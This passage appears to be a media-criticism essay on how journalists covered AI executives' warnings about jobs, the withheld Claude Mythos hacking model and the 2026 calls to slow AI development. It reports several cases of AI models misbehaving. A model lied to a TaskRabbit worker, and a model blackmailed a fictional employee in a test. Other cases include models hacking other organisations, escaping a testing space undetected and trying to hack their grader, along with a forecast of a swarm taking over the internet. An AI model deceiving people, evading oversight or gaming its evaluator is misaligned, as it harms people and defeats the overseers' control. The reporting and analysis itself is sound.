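In the comparison with climate change, Hassabis most resembles the head of an oil company calling for more climate research, because he runs a company that develops AI. Readers would recognize an oil executive's interest and would want to know what power the proposed bodies would have over the company. An IPCC for AI could publish assessments but could not stop DeepMind from releasing a model.

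After Demis Hassabis gave a second "60 Minutes" interview in 2025, VentureBeat introduced him as a "Nobel Prize-winning CEO" and "legendary AI researcher". He shared the 2024 chemistry prize for predicting the structures of proteins. The prize is excellent evidence that he understands AI, but weaker evidence that his forecasts are accurate, and it has no bearing on what Google gains from them.

### "A white-collar bloodbath"

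In an interview Axios published on 28 May 2025, Amodei told Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Mass unemployment is a lesser danger than extinction, but this is among the few warnings from an AI executive that the public will be able to check within a few years.

Axios paraphrased Amodei's forecast, and "bloodbath" was also the reporters' word. His direct quotations were less exact. In one, he described a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs." He has since repeated the forecast, so the paraphrase was probably fair, but readers can't tell how he qualified it.

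VandeHei and Allen disclosed part of Amodei's conflict of interest. Under the heading "An irony", they noted that he had spent that day onstage promoting AI products that could replace human workers, a week after Anthropic released a new model, Claude 4. They also included the charge that he was "just hyping it up", without attributing it to anyone in particular. Amodei responded that sceptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?", which is a reason to look for evidence but doesn't provide any.

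The interview included no independent economist. For "the other side", Axios turned to Sam Altman, who had written that a lamplighter from the past would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Altman was more optimistic, but he sold the same kind of product. Later that week, Axios's AI newsletter added a caution missing from the interview, that many economists expected a less extreme outcome.

The reporters listed 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike as signs that the change had begun. CrowdStrike was the only one of the three they quoted blaming AI. They also said, in their own voice, that the change could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs in a very short period". The most relevant data in the article came from Anthropic, whose research showed that people were still using AI mainly to help with their work rather than to replace it.

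Amodei also suggested that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue should go to the government, adding, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest." The tax would cost him money, but his competitors would have to pay it too, and they could all recover some of it from customers. Axios wrote that the tax could raise "trillions of dollars" but didn't say over what period. Raising even $1 trillion at 3% would take about $33 trillion in revenue, roughly the size of the American economy.

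### Two views of the forecast at CNN

Anderson Cooper interviewed Amodei on CNN the following evening. Cooper introduced him as "a well-known and respected tech CEO" and asked why he was raising the alarm when doing so was "not necessarily, I would think, in your best interest". Cooper was asking about motive, but his wording invited viewers to presume that the warning went against Amodei's interests. Amodei answered that "someone needs to say it". He acknowledged that he was building the technology he was warning about, but argued, as Hassabis had about a pause, that American rivals or China would carry on without Anthropic.

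Cooper's other questions were more productive. When he asked how soon the losses might come, Amodei called the exact impact "hard to estimate". Cooper then read him Altman's remark about the lamplighter, which Amodei thought too optimistic, though he conceded that things might turn out all right. Amodei therefore sounds much less certain in the full CNN transcript (2025) than in the Axios version.

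A day later, Allison Morrow, the network's senior business writer, argued instead that the warnings served his interests. "Amodei is a salesman," she wrote for CNN (2025), and his warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement). She called the forecast part of "the AI hype machine", a phrase quoted in Slashdot's *CNN Challenges Claim AI Will Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs*. Her argument works better for warnings about jobs than for warnings about extinction, because a prediction that AI can replace half of entry-level workers is close to a description of what employers would save on salaries by using the product.

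Morrow complained that Amodei had cited no research for the 50%, and asked the labour economist Aaron Sojourner about the scenario of 20% unemployment and 10% growth. He said it implied a jump of about 30% in labour productivity, the amount each hour of work produces. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Unemployment was then about 4%, so 96 of every 100 people in the labour force had jobs. If only 80 had jobs and they produced 10% more in total, output per worker would have to rise by about a third:

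1.10 × 96 / 80 = 1.32

Sojourner noted that productivity grew by only 2% to 3% when computers spread in the 1980s and 1990s. This comparison was a check on the scenario by someone with no AI product to sell, which neither Axios nor Cooper had offered. It shows that the scenario would be unprecedented, but not that it's impossible. It applies to the combination of growth and unemployment, not to the claim about entry-level jobs.

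Morrow's own account of the technology is now outdated. She wrote that chatbots could summarise documents and "write dumb emails" but soon reached their limits. Six months later, CBS reported that Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's computer code.

### Cooper asks again

Cooper worked for CBS as well as CNN, so he got a second chance in November 2025, when he interviewed Amodei for "60 Minutes". The summary of Cooper's *Why Anthropic's CEO spends so much time warning of AI's potential dangers* made the conflict explicit by describing Amodei as warning about AI "while also racing against competitors". Cooper told Amodei that some people called Anthropic's approach "safety theater" that was "good for business".

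CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports Amodei's answer that some things "just can be verified now", while only time would tell about others. He conceded that Anthropic would sometimes be wrong, but said "we're calling it as best we can". CBS also reported that he maintained his concerns were genuine.

Two other outlets described this answer very differently. In *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), Reason wrote that Amodei "equivocated", and quoted only the part about not always being right. It left out his best point, that outsiders could already verify some of Anthropic's claims. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, wrote that Amodei had denied the charge. But Amodei hadn't really addressed whether the warnings were good for business. He came closer in a later Fortune interview that Rogelberg quotes,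 where he said safety was still the company's main focus and that "businesses value trust and reliability".

Cooper also asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He had just said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions, and that this was one reason he supported regulation. His reply is disarming, but it doesn't address what regulation would do for Anthropic. Reason responded with the familiar charge of regulatory capture, using the lobbying frame in a headline that said the rules Amodei wanted were "Conveniently" ones "Anthropic Can Afford". Reason didn't mention that Anthropic had supported a California law exempting smaller developers.

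CBS's article covered Anthropic's commercial interests better. It said that Amodei had built the company's brand around safety, that the company was worth $183 billion, and that about 80% of its revenue came from business customers, whom the warnings hadn't driven away. But it quoted only Amodei and three of his employees, and identified critics only as "some in Silicon Valley". It relied on Anthropic for its account of a test in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional employee, and for the statements that most rival models did the same and that Claude no longer did so after changes.

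### The jobs forecast after 18 months

Counting from the Axios interview, the forecast period runs from late May 2026 to late May 2030. The first date has passed without anything like the predicted losses, but the forecast could still come true in the remaining three and a half years.

Amodei and the reporters covering him have also kept pushing back the forecast's end date. CBS wrote "within the next five years" in November 2025, which runs to November 2030. Amodei's essay of January 2026 again gave one to five years, which runs to January 2031. Axios quoted the essay as saying that AI would "disrupt" half of these jobs, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that they "will be eliminated". A job can be disrupted and still exist, so the two claims would need different evidence. Chief executives at Davos in January 2026 expected slower change than Amodei did, according to Fortune.

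The most quoted count of layoffs blamed on AI comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the bank's count of 208,000 layoffs with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. The count goes back to May 2023 and averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, but *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reported only about 1,200 in October 2026. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more of them out of work. Goldman's total is about 2% of that.

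The layoffs shouldn't be subtracted from the construction jobs, because a laid-off marketing assistant doesn't usually become an electrician and the building work will end when the data centres are finished. The layoff count is also uncertain. Goldman hasn't shown how it arrives at the number, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026). Companies that cut staff because of weak sales may blame AI, which would inflate the total, and the count leaves out posts that companies don't refill.

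Those empty posts matter most for entry-level jobs, which employers can eliminate just by not hiring. According to Reason, Stanford researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025. By August 2026, Faisal reports, they put it about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. The first figure is a fall from an earlier level and the second is a gap from an estimated one, so they don't show that the damage tripled. Both are in the direction Amodei predicted, but well short of half.

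Reason dismissed Amodei's forecast partly by quoting Robert Atkinson, a think-tank president, who said that losing half of these jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal labour-market turnover. But Amodei was talking about posts that disappear, whereas in normal turnover most people who leave a job find another one, or someone else fills the post.

Goldman's own forecast makes his look less wild than Morrow suggested. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that forecast, but adds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that Goldman considers the wave delayed and expects hiring and firing to stay low for another year. Displaced workers may find other jobs, so one in 11 doesn't mean 9% unemployment. If Goldman is right about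 the timing, though, a calm labour market in 2026 is weak evidence of what will happen in the next downturn.

Commentators have continued to argue about executives' motives. In April, Olson (2026) wrote in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* that executives had replaced talk of existential risk with talk of lost jobs because fear sells. A month later, the headline of Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026) said that Amodei was "changing the narrative". A reporter covering the change should still quote and date his May 2025 forecast so that readers can hold him accountable for it.

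### The case for the long interview

The best defence of these interviews is that they put claims on the record. Margaret Mitchell could refute the Bengali claim within a day because CBS had broadcast it. Economists will be able to test the jobs forecast in 2030 because Axios published a specific number and time frame.

The format also gives a reporter time for follow-up questions, but these interviewers made uneven use of it.

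| Interview | Who raised money or motive? | Outside expert? | What did the journalists check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai and Hassabis, CBS, April 2023 | Pelley, on competition with Microsoft | No | Whether five books existed |
| Amodei, Axios, May 2025 | The reporters, through the "irony" and unnamed critics | No | Layoffs at three companies, mostly not tied to AI |
| Amodei, CNN, May 2025 | Cooper, who suggested that the warning was costly | No | Nothing |
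| Amodei, CBS, November 2025 (written version) | Cooper, with "good for business" | No | Nothing independent of Anthropic |

Cooper's questioning improved between May, when he presented Amodei as candid, and November, when he put the opposite charge to him. An outside expert would still have helped more than a sharper question, because an executive can answer a question about motives with a sincere assurance that viewers cannot test. Readers learned more about the jobs scenario from Sojourner's single calculation than from anything Cooper drew out of Amodei.

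Editing is another limit. Fortune (2025) reported that "60 Minutes" broadcast 28 minutes of its 73-minute interview with President Trump in the autumn of 2025. CBS posted the full video and transcript online, so anyone could see what the producers had cut. Without a full transcript, viewers can't know whether an interviewer never asked about money or the producers cut the exchange. Editing can also make unrelated remarks seem connected. In the 2023 program, Pichai's remark that AI is partly a "black box" came straight after Manyika's remark about Bengali and sounded like a comment on it, though Pichai may have been answering another question.

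Less polished settings avoid some of this. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, the council's president, Mike Froman, asked Amodei about the cynical view that the warnings are marketing, and about 150 people in the hall could then ask their own questions. In February 2026, Amodei said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder. Listeners learned more about his business interest from that than from either of his television interviews with Cooper.

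## Claude Mythos and the model said to be too dangerous to release

Executives who warn that their product is dangerous are more persuasive if they hold it back than if they keep selling it, because they seem to be giving something up. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote text, because it said people could use it to mass-produce propaganda. It published a smaller version instead, then released the full model that November. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director at the time, had insisted that the world needed time to prepare, according to The Economist's *Mythical monster* (2026). Seven years later, as head of Anthropic, he held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding ways to break into computers.

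Anthropic's warning in 2026 was easier to check than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI was warning about what other people might do with fluent text, which nobody could test in advance. Far more powerful models have come out since "without unleashing Armageddon", as The Economist observed, which makes Anthropic's warning easy to mock. But Anthropic said its model had already found specific flaws in specific programs, and the maintainers of those programs could say whether it had.

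### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company had no plans to make the model generally available. It wanted to develop safeguards first, and it expected other AI developers to have similar models before long.

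Eleven partners got access to the model at the launch, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were all to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic valued the credits at its own prices, so each dollar of credit cost the company less than each dollar it donated. According to the announcement, once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic was planning to sell the model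 to some of the largest companies in the world while withholding it from the public.

### The evidence published the same day

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post, Anthropic security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how they tested the model. They gave it a program's source code in a sealed-off environment and asked it, in a prompt about a paragraph long, to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files. Another copy then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and interesting.

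Their clearest comparison used flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a separate test on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated programs, which neither of the earlier models had done.

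The post made more modest claims about the showpiece examples than the announcement did. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that this flaw wasn't critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack. Another was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, which is serious but less so than taking it over. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but the researchers noted that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since the thousand runs together cost nearly $20,000.

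Outsiders couldn't check most of the rest. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of them, the researchers instead published a hash, a digital fingerprint of a document that doesn't reveal its contents. When the document is released, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't been changed since the hash was published.

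A count of flaws means little without a false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. The post gave only partial information about this rate. The researchers hadn't yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, where a tool confirms each crash automatically. Professional reviewers had also looked at 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That percentage measures agreement about severity rather than the false-positive rate, and the reviewers had seen only a small part of the "thousands" of flaws.

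### How the first reports handled the claim

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Anthropic was "so worried about the damage Mythos could cause" that it was refusing to release the model. A reporter can confirm that a company says it is worried, but stating the worry as fact assumes the company is being candid. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) stayed closer to what was known by writing that the company was "warning" that the system might power cyberattacks.

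Three longer reports from the first four days can be compared on the six questions.

| Question | Roose, 7 April | Platformer, 7 April | Nolan, 10 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identified as the maker? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial interest? | Yes, including revenue | As possible "marketing hype" | As marketing, according to unnamed analysts |
| Policy interest? | No | No | No |
| First quotation from someone outside Anthropic and its partners | None | Alex Stamos, paragraph 10 | Spencer Whitman, paragraph 9 |
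| Check on the claim? | Partners' opinions | An expert's opinion | Another company's test, and experts' opinions |
| Dominant frame | Mixed | Candor | Mixed |

In *Anthropic Claims Its New A.I. Model, Mythos, Is a Cybersecurity ‘Reckoning’*, Roose (2026) was much more explicit about money than in his 2023 coverage of the extinction statement for the same newspaper. He wrote that Anthropic was making billions of dollars from its systems while drawing attention to their risks, and that it had announced the day before that its projected annual revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion. He also advised taking companies' claims about unreleased models "with a grain of salt".

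His reassurance on that point was weaker than it looked. He wrote that researchers with access had called the model a significant risk, and he quoted an executive at CrowdStrike, whose statement Anthropic had published with its own announcement. He disclosed that link, but when he quoted the head of Palo Alto Networks on hordes of AI agents, he didn't mention that this company was also a launch partner. Both firms sell protection against hackers, and both had just received early access to a tool that competitors who weren't invited didn't have. The online headline began "Anthropic Claims", but the print headline, "New A.I. Tool Blares Alarm On Security", didn't attribute the claim to anyone.

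Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* opened by disclosing that the writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. The writer cited this tie and AI companies' reputation for hyping their own dangers as reasons for calling outside experts. This is a good example of a disclosure changing the reporting, but the sourcing was still thin. The only independent security expert interviewed was Alex Stamos, who called the project "a big deal, and really necessary". The column made clear that Stamos worked for a security company himself.

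The most useful check came three days later, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that the security firm AISLE had given small, free models some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and that the models could spot several of them. She noted that AISLE gave the models only the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Finding a flaw in a short excerpt is much easier than finding it in a whole program, and a model that calls all code faulty will find it too. Whitman, of the security firm Gray Swan, told her that the hard parts were searching the whole program and then proving the flaw was real. AISLE sells AI tools that look for flaws, so it had a reason to show that nobody needs Mythos.

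None of the three reported the prices, though any of them could have said in one clause that the company warning about the model had already set a price for it.

### Fear as a sales technique

*Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, a BBC article by Thomas Germain, states the hype frame most fully. Critics in the article argue that companies market their products as powerful enough to threaten humanity, and that this distracts from the harm they already do. The linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", in a passage that the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab quotes in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

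"Unsubstantiated" was a fair description of the thousands of flaws that no outsider could examine in April, but not of the handful that Anthropic had described line by line and the software's maintainers had already fixed. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had told Roose that the aims were to raise awareness and to give "good actors a head start". Advertisements also raise awareness of a product's power, so Kaplan's explanation partly overlaps with the critics'.

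Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from the same month, traces how a company's report on its own product turns into a horror story. In 2023 OpenAI published an account of a test in which GPT-4 could not solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to help and told him it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story on television and in the *New York Times* as proof that AI can manipulate people.

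The transcripts show much more human help. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, had told the model to hire a person. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, dealt with the worker on its behalf, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. OpenAI's account left all this out, so Harari didn't make anything up. The essay calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy".

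With the missing prompts included, the model no longer appears to have acted on its own initiative, but it did still make up the lie about its eyesight. The essay, which is about how people lose the details of these tests, explains the lie as a chatbot's plausible continuation of a text. That doesn't make it harmless to the worker who believed it. On 14 April, Quanta Magazine corrected the essay's description of how humans had guided the model, but one sentence still wrongly attributes the instructions to OpenAI's researchers.

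Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI had, since its researchers published the gist of their prompts, but the details were still lost in the retelling. Carlini and colleagues had written that they "did not explicitly train" the model for hacking, that the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and that the model found and exploited flaws when a user told it to. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations said instead that the model had "independently developed" its capability "without any direction from Anthropic’s engineers". The article also described the 27-year-old flaw as a 27-year-old operating system.

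Experts made mistakes too. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected to a for-profit company making such decisions alone, but they also wrote incorrectly that Mythos had turned vulnerabilities "it found" in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Opus 4.6 had found the vulnerabilities, Mozilla had fixed them, and 181 was the number of successful attempts, not of separate attacks.

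### What outsiders found

Independent testing suggested that the warning was more than advertising. The first important test came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that had received access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do at all before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6.

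The institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed a second simulation, though a newer version later completed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Two trade publications ran opposite headlines about the same evaluation. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word doesn't appear in the institute's post, which called the model "a step up". Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the question was still unsettled. Computing's version reflects the institute's main result and Quinn's reflects its caveat, so a reader needed both.

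The best evidence for the sceptics came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a small program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) described a Mythos Preview report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl's 178,000 lines of code. His team spent several hours on them and decided that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools, and concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

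Stenberg had no competing product to sell, and he had the expertise to judge each finding. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in it over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were already gone. He also acknowledged that he was judging only one program, and that AI tools in general had become far better than traditional ones at finding flaws. His test didn't cover exploiting flaws, which was the subject of much of Anthropic's evidence.

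Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) focused on that distinction. The research group combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploiting known flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The group also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who had called the two models equal were relying on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had.

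Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The model may not account for all of this rise, because Anthropic had also given these organisations and others up to $100 million worth of computing to search with. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren’t just ‘hype’", a narrower claim than those in Anthropic's announcement or from its critics.

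Anthropic published the missing false-positive figures in May, in its first update on the project. It reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source software as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. So about one in ten of the checked reports was wrong, and more than a third were wrong or overrated, a worse result than readers would have expected from the 89% agreement reported in April.

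The figures were less flattering about five months after the launch, when Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Among the flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, more than twice the number in the ledger.

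Garrity saw the withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate of true findings. They are weak evidence for that, because more than 2,000 reported flaws were still waiting for an answer and maintainers often have nobody free to write a fix. The severity gap is harder to dismiss. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in how people rate them, but the ledger is public and others can repeat the count.

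### HAWK, and the withdrawal in June

Stronger confirmation came when the designers of HAWK, who had every reason to defend it, withdrew it the day after Anthropic reported an attack on it. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

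The designers' withdrawal of HAWK was a statement against interest, since they were giving up years of their own work. It is better evidence about the attack than any partner's endorsement could be. But nobody was using HAWK yet, so no one's messages were at risk, and a weakness in a mathematical design differs from a flaw in a browser. The episode shows that the model could find a weakness experts had missed, but it doesn't show how dangerous a public release would have been.

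Access to the model was also less restricted than intended. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using the model since its release, partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had apparently carried out no attacks with it. This is embarrassing for a company that had called the model a threat to national security, but one group's behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do.

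On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with guardrails that blocked risky uses. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reported that the preview had sent "shockwaves globally", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reported that the warning had caused "panic" among executives and officials. The two months before the public release fit the plan Anthropic had published in April, to build safeguards before a wider release. A cynic can also see them as a teaser campaign, since both phrases would suit an advertisement, but such a campaign wouldn't have required Anthropic to remove the ability that had made the model famous.

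On 12 June, three days after the public release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as one of several signs that the US government was licensing models in practice while denying that it required licenses.

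The export order isn't official proof of danger. It isn't a test result, and the administration already had a quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company demanded limits on military use of its models. The order does show that describing a product as a weapon can cost a company sales. Anthropic couldn't sell its best models for 19 days, a loss that the simple version of the hype frame leaves out.

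### What a reporter could have checked on 7 April

The announcement promoted a product, and its main claim about exploits was also true. Companies have the same reason to boast whether their product is remarkable or ordinary, so readers can learn very little from the boast alone.

Reporters could have checked some of Anthropic's evidence within hours. The company had named OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, and said the flaws it described in them now had fixes. The maintainers of each could have told a reporter whether the flaw was real, how serious it was, and whether Anthropic had told them about it. In its technical post, Anthropic had already said that the FFmpeg flaw wasn't critical.

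The company could have answered other questions by phone, such as how many of the "thousands" a person had looked at, how many of those had turned out to be wrong, and what the previous model found with the same budget. The last question would have raised Epoch AI's main doubt two months earlier. If the company had refused to answer, reporters could have usefully printed that too.

Finding an independent expert was harder, because most of the people who had used the model were partners, and anyone else was guessing. The AI Security Institute was an obvious place to call. If that failed, a reporter could have quoted a security specialist who had nothing to sell, and stated plainly that this person had no access to the model.

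The hashes could not be checked until Anthropic published the documents behind them, which it had promised to do no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw. For any flaw it had reported by the day of the announcement, the deadline was no later than 20 August, so an editor could have planned a follow-up for that date.

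## The September 2026 calls to slow down

Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos concerned a single model. That September, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry, including his own company, to develop AI more slowly, and Sam Altman said much the same within days. They could point to recent cases of AI models breaking into other organisations' computers, which the signers of the 2023 extinction statement could not.

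### The July incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, had hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta described a similar case in early August. Veiga (2026) described all three cases for the Associated Press (AP) in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) added that OpenAI's models had coordinated their escape from a secure testing space without their developers detecting it.

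Unlike forecasts of catastrophe, these disclosures concern models that already exist, which makes them much more like a carmaker's recall notice. A cynic could still say such admissions make the models sound powerful, but reporters didn't have to rely on the companies' word. Hugging Face could say whether anyone had attacked its servers, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation of the incident on 26 August.

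The incidents showed that models could attack targets nobody had chosen for them, but not whether or when models could cause a catastrophe. Veiga also noted that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which makes those cases weaker evidence about models in ordinary use.

### From a resignation to the United Nations

The chief executives did not start the campaign for a slowdown. In a 28 July petition called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI if it began to advance beyond human control. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes,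 as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also rejected the suspicion that the warnings are advertising, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said he had heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they toned down for the press.

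This is useful evidence that the executives are sincere, because Coxon was criticising his colleagues and had heard them talk when no reporter was present. But he named nobody, so a reporter would have to find a second witness. His account is also evidence only of what people at the companies believe. He had worked among them for three years, and the knowledge bias that Eagly and her colleagues described could affect him as much as them.

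*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. An employee who publicly says that his employer has no plan for such a danger, shortly before it sells shares, risks more than a chief executive who says that the industry should be careful.

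The posts reached 100 million people, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September that lawmakers, including some who rarely engaged with AI policy, responded more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic employees. A researcher who gives up his job fits the pattern that surprising speakers are persuasive. The July incidents had probably also made lawmakers more willing to listen.

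Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Altman argued for pacing in a *Fortune* interview released the same day. He then wrote on X that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quotes that post and reports that he wanted companies to start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. Altman's definition is hard to hold him to, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast the company could otherwise go.

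On 23 September, Altman addressed a United Nations Security Council session on AI. Compton and Lachter (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, that Altman and Amodei both urged world leaders to work together on governing the technology.

### Amodei's forecast and his plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with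 a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The forecast period runs from March to September 2027, which is unusually soon for a warning of this kind. But Amodei was predicting what a swarm could do, so an uneventful year wouldn't refute him. He could say that safeguards worked or that no such swarm got loose. Reporters should therefore ask him now which test results would count for or against the forecast. One possible test is to measure how many well-defended machines a group of agents can take over in a sealed-off simulation.

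His plan has three steps:

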